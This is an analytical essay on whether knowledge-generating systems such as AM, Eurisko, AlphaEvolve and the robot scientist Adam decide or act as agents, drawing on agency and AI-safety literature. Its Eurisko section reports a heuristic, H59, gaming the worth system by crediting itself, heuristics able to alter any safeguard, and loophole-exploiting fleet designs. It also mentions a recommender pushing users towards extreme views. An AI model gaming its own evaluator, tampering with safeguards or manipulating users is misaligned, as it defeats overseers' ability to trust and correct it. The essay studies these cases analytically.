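# Knowledge-generating systems as non-agentic resources

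## What counts as generating knowledge without deciding or acting

A knowledge-generating system is an automated system that adds new concepts, findings, probabilities or answers to a lasting record, called a store. The store can be a database, a collection of concepts, a set of probabilities or the weights of a trained model (the numbers that training adjusts). Such systems date back to the 1970s. They include programs that look for new mathematical concepts, laboratory robots that run their own experiments, forecasting systems and today's language models.

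People disagree about whether a system that generates knowledge also makes decisions. On one view, it is a resource, like a library that extends itself, and it neither decides nor acts. On the other, someone has to choose what to investigate and what counts as an answer, and a system that makes those choices itself is deciding. The disagreement matters in practice because agents may pose risks that other systems do not. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) want a way to recognise agents because a system that competently pursues a goal may do so in ways its designers did not foresee, and may gather resources or protect itself along the way. If a system can produce knowledge without being an agent, people could perhaps have the knowledge without that danger.

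### A library that writes its own books

An imaginary library has no librarians. A program reads everything on the shelves, finds a question that no book answers, works out an answer, prints it as a new book and shelves it. The library lends to anyone who comes in but never contacts anyone, and nothing in it changes based on what borrowers do with the books.

The resource claim is that a system like this can extend its store of knowledge without being an agent. (Eric Drexler, who writes on AI and nanotechnology, similarly argues that intelligence in general is a resource.) A stronger version adds that the library makes no decisions either.

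The designer objection starts from the program's choice of question. Because there are endless questions that no book answers, the program's designers had to give it a rule for picking one, such as "take the question that the most existing books touch on", and another for when an answer is good enough to print. These are decision criteria, meaning rules, scores or thresholds that determine which option the system selects. According to the objection, the library therefore does decide, and it does so by standards that somebody gave it. Designers can set such standards without meaning to. If they tune the program on lending records because those are the data they have, the library will come to favour books that people borrow, even though nobody wrote that preference into the code.

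How widely the objection applies depends on the meanings of "decision", "action" and "agent", which people do not clearly distinguish in ordinary speech. A decision is a selection among options by some standard of better and worse. An action is an output that a system selects for its effect on the outside world. An agent is a system that selects its outputs for their effects and would select differently if the effects were different.

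Under these definitions, the bolder version is hard to defend. A library that writes about tides when it could have written about moths has selected by some standard, and that is a decision, whoever supplied the standard. It does not follow that the library acts. It would be acting if it picked tides because a book on tides would bring in more visitors or change the harbour authority's plans. If it picked tides because it had few books on them, it would only be making a decision about the store. The designer objection can therefore be right about deciding and still leave the resource claim standing, provided that a system can go on deciding without starting to select for effects, though most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

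### What it takes for knowledge to accumulate

Philosophers have mostly analysed knowledge as something a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* analyses sentences of the form "S knows that p", where S is a knowing subject and p is a proposition. A shelf of books is not obviously a knowing subject, which raises the question of whether knowledge can grow in a library if the description leaves out the knower.

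In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on AI safety, Alex Flint asks how anyone could check, in physical terms, a claim that knowledge is accumulating in one region of a sealed system, such as a shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, explains the concern behind the question. A robot vacuum cleaner that had built up a sophisticated model of human psychology would be alarming, and questioning it would not help if nobody could trust its answers. Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that would apply to a physical system without assuming in advance where the agents or computers are. He tests four definitions in the series and finds a counterexample to each.

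By the simplest definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like the rest of the system, as a ship's chart comes to look like the coast. This works for a paper chart but not for one saved as a computer file, because the charges in a memory chip look nothing like a coast, and no single snapshot of the chip would reveal what the chart depicts.

Mutual information does better here. It measures how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another, and it is the gap between the entropy of the two things taken separately and the entropy of the pair:

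$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$$

Entropy is, roughly, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin down a configuration. If knowing A saves M questions about B, the two share M bits of mutual information. An experimenter could apply this measure to the container by running the whole set-up many times, with some object in a different place each time, while a computer with a camera looks for it. The computer's memory ends up sharing information with the object's position, whatever code the memory uses. But the light also reaches the computer's case and disturbs electrons there, so the case ends up with information about the object as well. By this measure, a rock in orbit would count as having a great deal of knowledge about human affairs. The measure also fails for self-knowledge. A computer that maps its own processor with an electron microscope is surely learning something, but its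 mutual information with itself equals its entropy, which does not rise as the map fills in.

Flint's repair was to count only information that sits in a digital abstraction layer. This is a way of grouping a system's fine-grained physical states so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. Memory cells group into "high" and "low" like this, and DNA groups into four bases, at two bits each. This excludes the stray photons on the computer case but still counts the video camera's recordings. A camera that records everything and analyses nothing holds at least as much information about its surroundings as a computer that has reduced the same footage to a working model, because processing old observations cannot add mutual information with the world. On this definition, turning footage into a model is never a gain. That is especially awkward for the self-writing library,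 which makes all its new books out of old ones and so would never gain any knowledge by this measure.

The remaining idea, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, is that knowledge shows up in what a system does. For example, a computer is listening for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it once. As it narrows down its estimate of the satellite's position, its chance of success depends more and more on the satellite really being there, so gaining knowledge makes it less robust. Flint turned this into a test that moves a system into different surroundings at some moment and compares its performance with how it would have done there from the start. A go-kart that has modelled the right-hand bend ahead will do badly if someone swaps in a left-hand bend at the last second. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects, performs the same in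 both cases. Adding a data recorder to the cruder kart doesn't change this, so the test avoids the camera problem.

The action definition fails when a ship's crew charts a coastline but the ship sinks with the chart before anyone steers by it. Under that definition, no knowledge accumulated on the ship, yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map taking shape.

This counterexample is the most useful one for the resource claim because it separates knowledge from use. If the chart is knowledge even though nobody ever acts on it, a store of knowledge can grow without leading to any action. But the ship's crew were agents who chose which coast to follow, took the soundings and judged when a line was good enough to ink in. The example therefore shows knowledge with no action after it, but doesn't show whether knowledge can come about without action before it.

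It is also not obvious why the chart counts as knowledge. In the discussion under the post, one reader suggested that people call it knowledge because they expect maps to be legible to somebody, and so tacitly assume a possible reader. Another pointed out that someone could equally well retrieve the go-kart's data recorder and read it, so either both count or neither does. For this reader, the difference is how much computation it takes to get from the record to a better decision, which is not much for a chart and a lot for raw sensor data. This seems right, though it makes the knowledge in a store relative to possible users and what they might want it for. That does not turn the store into an agent, but a designer who wants the library to add knowledge, and not just text, has to have some reader in mind.

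### Two things people mean by "agent"

The word "agent" is also poorly defined. Gardner and Baulin (2025) reviewed the literature in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* and found no agreed definition, while the broad formal ones include thermostats and even soap bubbles. Their scheme reserves "non-agentic" for tools that do not give the impression of agency. This does not help much with the library, because adding a conversational interface would be enough to change its category.

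Most of the confusion comes from using "agent" or "optimizer" in two senses. Sometimes the word means a program that searches internally for the option that scores best, such as one that works out the cheapest animal feed that meets a list of nutrient limits. At other times it means a system that selects its outputs for their effects on its surroundings. A system can fit either description without fitting the other. The feed program searches, but it does not choose among recipes by how printing them will affect the farmer. A simple reinforcement learner, a program that training shapes by reward, may not search at all. It looks up the current situation in a table and gives the listed response, yet it still steers its surroundings towards states that bring reward, because training filled in the table that way.

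Every search affects the world, because it runs on a physical computer that draws current and warms the room, but the feed program does not rank recipes by those effects. Training is a more serious concern. If influencing people happens to work, a training process that reinforces whatever works can turn a mere searcher into a system that selects for effects, from the outside and without anyone intending it. Much of the long-running dispute over whether a "tool" AI differs from an agent is about this shift from searching to selecting for effects.

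*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) draws a related distinction between a system's purpose, which is what its designers optimize it to do, and its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Every AI system has a purpose, but it may not have a goal. Tuning the library on lending records gives it the purpose of being popular without, by that alone, giving it a goal. The designer objection shows that systems have purposes. To refute the resource claim, it must also show that they have goals.

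Agency may also come in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it into seven capacities, each on a sliding scale: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. They remark that programs which recognise handwritten digits, or AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, do not usually count as agents, since they take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. This supports the resource claim. But they also write that "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." Acting tests expectations, and they argue that intelligence in nature developed alongside the capacity to learn by doing. If so, a system that never acts is limited in what it can find out. This does not make the resource claim false, but it may restrict the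 claim to knowledge that can be drawn from existing material, leaving out questions that only a new experiment would answer.

### Would it adapt?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently, which an experimenter could in principle test. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent because it would probably change that price on learning that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were widened.

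Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can go left or right. The floor is icy: the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Cheese lies on the right with probability q = 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. Change q to 0.1 and the two numbers swap, so the mouse should turn left. Or leave the cheese alone and make the ice so bad that p = 0.25. Now too the mouse should head left, in order to slip right. If its behaviour follows these changes, it is choosing for the sake of the cheese. The mouse has to be aware of the change, for instance through repeated trials. A change that it has no way of learning about proves nothing either way.

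Knowledge-generating systems also change their outputs when the world changes, so telling them apart from agents takes one more step. New measurements of the tides, for example, should change what the library writes about tides. The paper deals with this by supposing that the output no longer affects anything. The mouse responds to what its choice will bring about, so if the choice no longer affected where it ended up, the position of the cheese would stop making a difference to what it chose. New measurements would still change what belongs in the book on tides even if nobody could ever open it, because the library responds to evidence about the world.

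An encyclopedia clearly fails the test. If readers started using its entry on foxglove to poison people, the printed text would stay the same. The encyclopedia and its editorial office together pass, because the editors would probably remove the dose from the next edition.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would likely have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems produced by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen. On this account, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

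A chess program that searches ahead through the legal moves is harder to classify. If someone enters a new rule under which giving checkmate loses the game, the program will choose different moves, so on the board it selects for effects. But if moving the queen to a certain square also cut the power to the hospital next door, the program would still play the move if it was good, because it contains nothing about hospitals. It is an agent within the game but not outside it. Even its agency within the game is open to dispute, since entering a new rule might count as informing the program or as rebuilding it. If it counts as rebuilding, the chess program is in the same position as the thermostat.

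The test also makes the designer objection more precise. If its designers count as part of the system, the library is very likely an agent, but so are the thermostat and the encyclopedia. The objection therefore fails to separate the library from things that are not agents. To succeed, it needs a case where the criteria inside the system keep responding to effects after the designers are no longer involved.

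Designers can produce such cases by accident. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that nudges users towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. An earlier design tried to prevent this by having the recommender optimize predicted clicks, based on a model of the user's original opinions, instead of real clicks. Whether that works depends on how engineers built the model. If they fitted it to past click data, as is common, then a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, which changes the recommendations. The system is then adapting to its own influence on people. If they built the model some other way, the system need not adapt like this. The diagram that accompanied the design fits both versions.

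Even a system that only estimates can count as an agent. In a common training setup, a "critic" estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. The trainers grade the critic only on accuracy, using the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. Under the method in *Discovering Agents*, both the actor and the critic are agents, the critic because its estimate affects its grade. Taken literally, this test makes any forecaster whose trainers grade it on accuracy an agent that aims at its grade. A defender of the resource claim could reasonably reply that a grade in training is not an effect on the outside world, but that reply depends on where one draws the boundary of the outside world.

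### Agency and the frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a choice of this sort is unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a set of commitments the observer brings, which they call a reference frame.

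The boundary of a system can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which for some activities is best seen as part of the person. The boundary of a learning program can include the whole neural network and its random number generator, or just the last few layers. On the source of action, Kenton and colleagues say that finding an agent is relative to the choice of variables in the causal model. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

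Goals are the hardest of the four. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of 20°, and a rock can be described as aiming to convince all observers that it is a rock. A classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour shows that a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone never determines the goal. Ruling out absurd goals requires an extra principle, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we speak of goals where doing so helps us understand the system.

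The paper offers a philosophical argument and leaves an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof for later. It also calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems stronger than its examples support. Some boundaries can be better than others even if somebody has to draw them, and the paper itself mentions predictive and explanatory power as possible grounds for choosing between frames. Still, its argument does imply that the claim "the library is not an agent" is incomplete until someone specifies where the library ends and which effects count.

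A frame that suits the resource claim draws the boundary around the running system and leaves designers and readers outside. A grade in training counts as internal, but if the system picks an output because it will change the world and so improve the grade, that output is still an action. In this frame, the encyclopedia and the finished thermostat are not agents, and neither is the library as long as nothing in it responds to the effects of its books. The chess program is an agent only if the board counts as part of the world.

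### Where a decision can enter

A single piece of knowledge in the library passes through six points where someone or something has to make a decision, and who decides can differ from one point to the next.

| Point | The designer decides by | The system decides by | The user decides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to study | fixing the topics, or the rule that ranks them | ranking questions that no designer listed | asking the question |
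| How to get evidence | choosing the data or the instruments | choosing what to read or test next | supplying data, approving a test |
| What to accept | setting a threshold of proof | fitting the threshold to the case | taking a probability and drawing the line |
| What to output | fixing the format and what to withhold | selecting which findings to show | choosing which book to open |
| What the output causes | letting effects into training, or keeping them out | selecting an output for its effects | acting on the answer |
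| Who uses it | controlling access | choosing its recipients | passing the answer on |

The columns for designer and system overlap, and most of the designer objection concerns cases that belong in both. When a program applies its maker's rule to options the maker never saw, the program makes the selection by its maker's standard. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a clear example. Chai and Railton note that it came up with entirely novel moves, and that its developers found its play improved as they removed human input. It did not invent the aim of winning. It would be misleading to say that the developers chose those moves or that they had nothing to do with them.

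A system can make a decision at one of these points without acting. Choosing a topic or setting a threshold can concern only what the store contains. Gathering evidence is closer to acting, because a system that orders its own experiments selects outputs for their effects, at least on a test tube. Having effects is not enough to make an output an action. Every book that someone reads has some effect, and a book on tides may lead an engineer to move a harbour wall, but the library starts to act only when it selects books for the effects they will have.

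The library has least control over how it is used. In the training arrangement above, the critic only estimates and the actor only follows its advice, yet Kenton and colleagues observe that together they are trying to influence the world in an ordinary, practical sense. A borrower with a goal uses the library much as the actor uses the critic, so the borrower and library together can pass the adaptation test even if the library itself never changes.

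## The Automated Mathematician: discovery by criteria its designer wrote

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University in the 1970s, was one of the first programs to choose its own research topics. People usually expand the name as "Automated Mathematician", though Lenat had dropped the original meaning of the letters by the time he finished. The program started with some simple ideas about sets and added concepts and conjectures to them, without a list of theorems to reach. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) explains many of the rules the program followed, so a reader can often trace a topic it chose back to something Lenat wrote. This makes AM a good test of the designer objection.

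### How AM chose its next task

AM's store began with 115 concepts, such as set union and equality, and grew to about 300 before the computer ran out of time or memory. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, which Lenat called facets, for things like its definition, examples, generalizations and worth (a number from 0 to 1000). Most facets began empty. AM's basic activity was to pick one facet of one concept and try to fill it in, or to check what was already there.

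About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this work. Each had an "if" part that tested the current situation and a "then" part that could propose a task, create a concept, or add or remove an entry in a facet. AM put proposed tasks on a list called the agenda, along with the reasons for doing them. When it finished a task or used up the time allotted to it, AM moved on to the task with the highest priority at that point.

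The order of tasks mattered because AM could carry out only a small share of them. Two hundred concepts with twenty empty facets each make 4,000 tasks, and each task took ten to twenty seconds of processor time. Lenat estimated that, at a typical moment, an observer would consider about six of the thousands of available tasks reasonable.

Every reason for a task had a rating R between 0 and 1000, and one formula combined the ratings into a priority:

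$$\text{priority} = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}{1000}\right) \times \left(0.2\,W_{\text{act}} + 0.3\,W_{\text{facet}} + 0.5\,W_{\text{concept}}\right)$$

The three W terms are the worths of the kind of act (such as checking or filling in), the facet and the concept. In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of the squared ratings is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. With worths of 100 for checking, 700 for examples and 800 for primes, the second factor is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. AM also used this number to budget the task's time and memory, allowing roughly a tenth of it in seconds and half of it in memory cells.

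A full cycle shows where such reasons came from. In Lenat's illustration, AM is looking for examples of list equality, the relation that holds between two identical lists. One heuristic has it test random pairs of lists, and only two of the 244 pairs match. Another heuristic applies when a relation holds for some pairs but less than 5% as often as it fails. Here the ratio is 2/242, or about 0.8%, so the heuristic proposes the new task of finding generalizations of list equality, because a slightly looser relation might be more interesting. It sets the rating of this reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363.

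Suppose the act, the facet and the concept together contribute 600. The new task enters the agenda with a priority of 0.363 × 600, or about 218. If another heuristic later proposes the same task for a different reason rated 400, the square root rises to 540 and the priority to 324. Once the task reaches the top of the agenda, AM loosens the definition in various ways and stores the results as new concepts, whose empty facets produce new tasks, and the cycle repeats. When AM generalized equality in this way, it produced the relation "has the same size as", on which it built the natural numbers.

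Lenat made up the formula as a first guess and expected to replace it. His experiments suggested that its exact form hardly mattered, as long as new or better reasons raised a task's priority, repeated ones did not, and tasks about worthier concepts ranked higher. Changing the 5% threshold to 1% or 25% made almost no difference, but tampering with a few key concepts, such as equality, had a huge effect. Most of Lenat's influence therefore came through the starting concepts and the small rules that rated individual reasons. He wrote each of those rules by hand, and AM could not make new ones.

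### What AM found and where it stalled

Once AM had the concept of numbers, it soon defined the arithmetic operations. It reached multiplication in four separate ways, including through repeated addition and through the sizes of power sets (a power set is the set of all subsets of a set). AM gave multiplication a high worth because the four versions turned out to be equivalent. Reversing multiplication led to divisors, and a heuristic about extreme cases then created separate concepts for numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. The numbers with two divisors are the primes, and they gained worth when AM found that every number with three divisors seemed to be the square of a prime.

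From there, AM conjectured that every number factors into primes in exactly one way. It also defined the numbers that are the sum of two primes, generated 18 examples and recorded that every even number above 2 seemed to be such a sum, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM printed a prediction that this conjecture would be "cute but useless", because it had derived primes from division and the conjecture was about addition. It then printed a warning that no task on its agenda was rated above 200, but carried out the top task anyway because it had no rule for stopping.

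AM could not prove anything, so all of this remained conjecture backed by examples, and nearly all of it was already known. The exception was the numbers with unusually many divisors. AM picked them out by the same rule about extremes, and they led Lenat to some mathematics he believed to be new.

AM never reached fractions, remainders or greatest common divisors. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties and dropped it. Its choices got worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. Lenat attributed this to the heuristics. Good heuristics for a field often summarize hindsight, and AM had great difficulty forming them for the new fields it opened.

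### How much of the mathematics was already there

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned how much AM had really discovered. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), they compared Lenat's general account of the program with the details in his appendices, and argued that although its performance was impressive, its techniques were obscure. One of their examples was AM's route to the natural numbers, which relied on an operation called Canonize. Lenat had supplied Canonize at the start, with its own heuristics, and it looked tailor-made for the purpose. If a designer writes a rule that will produce numbers once the program applies it to equality, the program's "discovery" of numbers is close to looking up something the designer had stored.

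Lenat's own example of an agenda entry has a small mismatch of the kind that worried them. The task is to find examples of sets, for three reasons rated 100, 100 and 200. The square root of the sum of their squares is 245, so the formula cannot give a priority above 245 even if every worth is at the maximum of 1000. The entry lists a priority of 300, as does *Control Structure* (1976), a draft of the chapter. Perhaps Lenat just picked a round number, but anyone trying to rebuild AM from the text could not tell.

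In their reply in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown trace much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts, and ask where the meaning of its discoveries lay. Lenat had already explained the idea in detail in *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on AM's successor. AM stored each definition as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering those programs. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" produces the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible mathematical object. This worked so often because John McCarthy had designed Lisp with close ties to the foundations of mathematics. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, random changes stopped producing anything useful,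 which helps explain why AM stalled.

I think this answer concedes a good deal. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

Lenat also shaped AM's results without noticing, and did not work out what Lisp had contributed until years later. But Lisp affected which options came up much more than how AM ranked them.

### Does AM decide?

The objector argues that AM made decisions because it used Lenat's standard of interest to select what to study. Lenat's description supports this argument, since he wrote that the program's "sole aim" was to maximize the interestingness of what it did. According to the draft chapter, nobody could ask AM to find the single best task, because the criteria depend on personal taste and hindsight.

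A defender of the resource claim can answer that a fixed criterion is just the designer's decision carried out by machine. Whether this answer works depends on how much the criterion leaves open. An executor has nothing to decide if a will leaves a house to the eldest child, but has to compare the children if it leaves the house to whichever child needs it most, even though the deceased set the standard. AM was closer to the second case. Lenat decided that extreme cases were worth examining, but he did not decide that AM should study numbers with unusually many divisors, because he had not thought of them. Lenat wrote the standard, but AM made the selection, and that is enough to count as a decision.

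Another answer is that ranking entries in a store is not acting on the world. The evidence for this is strong, since proposing tasks, creating concepts and editing facets all change the store, and AM could test its mathematical conjectures by calculation, without directing a laboratory. But AM also printed its results for a human observer, and Lenat cared what that observer thought, which gives the objection some support. He noted that a person watching AM could follow every task and that a few bizarre choices would lower their opinion of it. One of his arguments against filling in a facet for no reason was that "it won't dazzle the user as a brilliant choice of activity".

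Lenat wrote the rules with their effect on people in mind, but AM had no measure of anyone's opinion. If observers had preferred dull tasks, the agenda would have stayed the same until Lenat rewrote the heuristics. Impressing people was a purpose of the program but not a goal it pursued. Users could also steer AM by choosing a different task from the top of the list. In one session, AM stopped investigating the numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. When Lenat's team repeated the session and a user told AM to continue, it found that the odd numbers in this set are exactly those two greater than an odd prime. The user's instruction changed what AM did, but AM had not chosen its tasks in order to get that instruction.

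The phrase "sole aim" also overstates what the program did. AM took the task with the highest priority and did not look ahead, so it would never choose a dull task in order to reach a more interesting agenda later.

This defence, however, depends on what the ratings measured, not on how the agenda was designed. Suppose Lenat had rated concepts by their usefulness to codebreakers and updated the ratings automatically from reports of which ciphers had been broken. AM could have kept the same list and formula and would still only have ranked entries in a store, but it would have been selecting concepts for their effects on the world. Judging whether a system of this kind acts therefore requires checking what information determines its ratings.

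Any search needs some order, because a computer working through a list has to start somewhere, whether with the newest item, the oldest or the one with the best score. Having an order is therefore not enough to make something an agent, since even a printer queue has one. But unlike taking the oldest item first, AM's formula requires a view about which items are better, so its order is not neutral. Because AM reached only a fraction of its tasks, the order also determined what the store would ever contain. Anyone consulting it would have found plenty about divisors and nothing about remainders. That is a reason to worry about bias in the store, which is a separate problem from agency.

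### Eurisko and the rules that rewrote themselves

Lenat's rules changed in Eurisko, though all of these answers assume that they stay as he wrote them. After AM stalled, Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, added two steps to his model of how theories grow. The learner occasionally condenses its experience into new heuristics, and more rarely it changes how it represents the field. Eurisko followed this model. It stored each heuristic as a concept with its own worth, so heuristics could examine, alter and replace one another.

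One such revision began with a heuristic called H12. Because H12 had often been useful, another heuristic led Eurisko to generalize it by replacing an "and" with an "or" in the test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed its test much more often but was never actually relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The rule that survived intact was never to replace "and" with "or" in the "if" part of a heuristic.

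No person wrote that rule, and it governed what Eurisko tried afterwards. But Lenat wrote the system of worth by which Eurisko kept the rule, so the claim that the machine only carries out its designer's decision must now rest on that system. The claim can hold however much a machine rewrites its lower-level rules, as long as it cannot change the standard at the top.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999, close to the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first they could not see why it scored so highly. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Preventing this kind of behavior was hard because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could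 not modify it.

H59 did well by the standard Lenat wrote but badly by the one he intended. This illustrates the designer objection's point that designers can encode criteria without noticing, but it does not make H59 an agent. H59 was a fixed rule that would have kept adding its name even if credit had stopped counting. The process that kept H59 was more responsive, since H59 would not have had that score to recommend it if adding its name had earned no worth. Eurisko as a whole therefore favoured rules for their effect on its own records, but those records were inside the system, so this was still not an action under the definitions used here.

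Lenat's part in the process makes that boundary less secure. Every morning, after about twelve hours of machine time, he reviewed the results on one of Eurisko's projects, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he "understood and liked". A rule could then gain worth through its effect on a person. Lenat was judging the rules on their merits, and he reports none that gained his approval any other way. But a rule that merely looked good to him would also have gained worth, and protecting the code would not have prevented that.

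Eurisko also adjusted its behaviour to its users. Lenat wanted it to make a good first impression because it depended on outside experts to test it and add to its knowledge. The program guessed a user's profession and patience from small signs, such as the keys they pressed at startup. It behaved like an obedient assistant with mathematicians but stayed in charge with AI researchers, who enjoyed seeing a program do so. This is closer to action than anything in AM, because the behaviour was meant to affect the person watching. Most of the adaptation still came from Lenat, who had written the rules about what each group liked and reports that Eurisko learned very little about users for itself.

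### Searching against an evaluator that people wrote

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between designs, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into new design rules. Most human players entered about twenty large ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%.

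The simulated battle was an evaluator, a procedure that people write to score the results of a search. Under its rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, and the ship fought on as before. Lenat acknowledged that most of the discoveries were loopholes in the rules and would be of little use to a real navy. Within the game, Eurisko selected designs for their effects, and its designs changed when the effects did, much as a chess program's moves would. But Lenat entered the new rules and took the fleets to the tournament.

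AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, divides the work in a similar way. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Language models propose edits, the evaluator scores the edited programs, and later proposals build on the better ones. The models take the place of Eurisko's hand-built rules for altering code, and they can make sensible changes to programs far longer than the Lisp fragments AM handled well. AlphaEvolve can also revise the instructions it gives the models, but it cannot revise the evaluator. Lenat arrived at roughly the same arrangement after H59.

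Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a coding agent, but whether it selects outputs for their effects on the world depends on the evaluator. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, instead of the 49 that Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The score depended only on arithmetic, not on how people might use the method.

Another result was a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The evaluator was a simulator built from records of past workloads, so the search favoured rules for their predicted effects on real machines. The search responded only to the simulator, so it could not have accounted for any side effect that the simulator left out. But if engineers rebuild the simulator from newer records, the next search will respond to the effects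 of the last rule, much like the recommender whose engineers fit its user model to past clicks.

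## The robot scientist Adam: knowledge that has to be got by experiment

AM could test a conjecture by calculating more examples, but finding out what a particular gene does in a yeast cell requires growing the yeast and observing it. In the early 2000s a team led by Ross King, then at Aberystwyth in Wales, built machines to do such experiments without a scientist directing each step, and called them robot scientists. A later paper from King's group, *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024), describes a robot scientist as AI coupled to laboratory robotics that "has agency to test hypotheses". If that is right, the resource claim is doubtful wherever only an experiment can supply the knowledge.

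### A closed loop of hypothesis and experiment

Brewer's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and around 30% of them still had no known function when *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) described the first machine. Biologists can obtain yeast strains that each lack one gene and learn what the gene did from what the strain can no longer do. Yeast makes its own amino acids through chains of chemical reactions, and many genes each code for an enzyme, a protein that drives one of these reactions. Without that gene, the strain may stop growing until someone adds a substance from later in the chain. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of a strain without the gene YPR060C. It does not grow on a basic medium, even with added chorismate, but grows with added prephenate. The missing enzyme is therefore probably the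 one that turns chorismate into prephenate.

King's first robot scientist automated this reasoning for the reactions that make three of the amino acids. It started from a model of those reactions written in Prolog, a logic programming language. In each round, the program proposed enzymes that a missing gene might code for and worked out what each hypothesis predicted for the available experiments. It then chose one experiment and instructed a robot to mix yeast and growth medium on a plastic plate. A plate reader measured the growth, and the program discarded the hypotheses whose predictions didn't match. People still carried the plates to and from the incubator.

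In the trial, the robot had to rediscover what biologists already knew. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, it had eight strains and nine substances, which it could add one or two at a time. That made 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days to run. The team allowed five rounds, or about ten days.

### Choosing the experiment with the lowest expected cost

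The nine substances differed enormously in price. On the team's relative scale, anthranilate cost 10 and phosphoenol pyruvate cost 9,375. The program therefore tried to minimise the expected cost of getting down to one hypothesis. Finding the best possible sequence of tests is computationally intractable in general, so it used an approximation:

$$EC(H,T) \approx \min_{t \in T}\left[\,C_t + \bar{C}\left(p(t)\,J_{H^+} + (1-p(t))\,J_{H^-}\right)\right], \qquad J_H = -\sum_{h \in H} p(h)\,\lfloor \log_2 p(h) \rfloor$$

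Here H is the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, and T is the set of available tests. C_t is the price of test t, and C̄ is the average price of the other tests. The probability of a positive result, p(t), is the combined probability of the hypotheses that predict one. H⁺ is the set of hypotheses that would remain after a positive result, and H⁻ is the set that would remain after a negative one. J estimates how many more yes-or-no tests it would take to identify the right hypothesis. It is the entropy of the hypotheses, except that the number of tests for each hypothesis is rounded up to a whole number.

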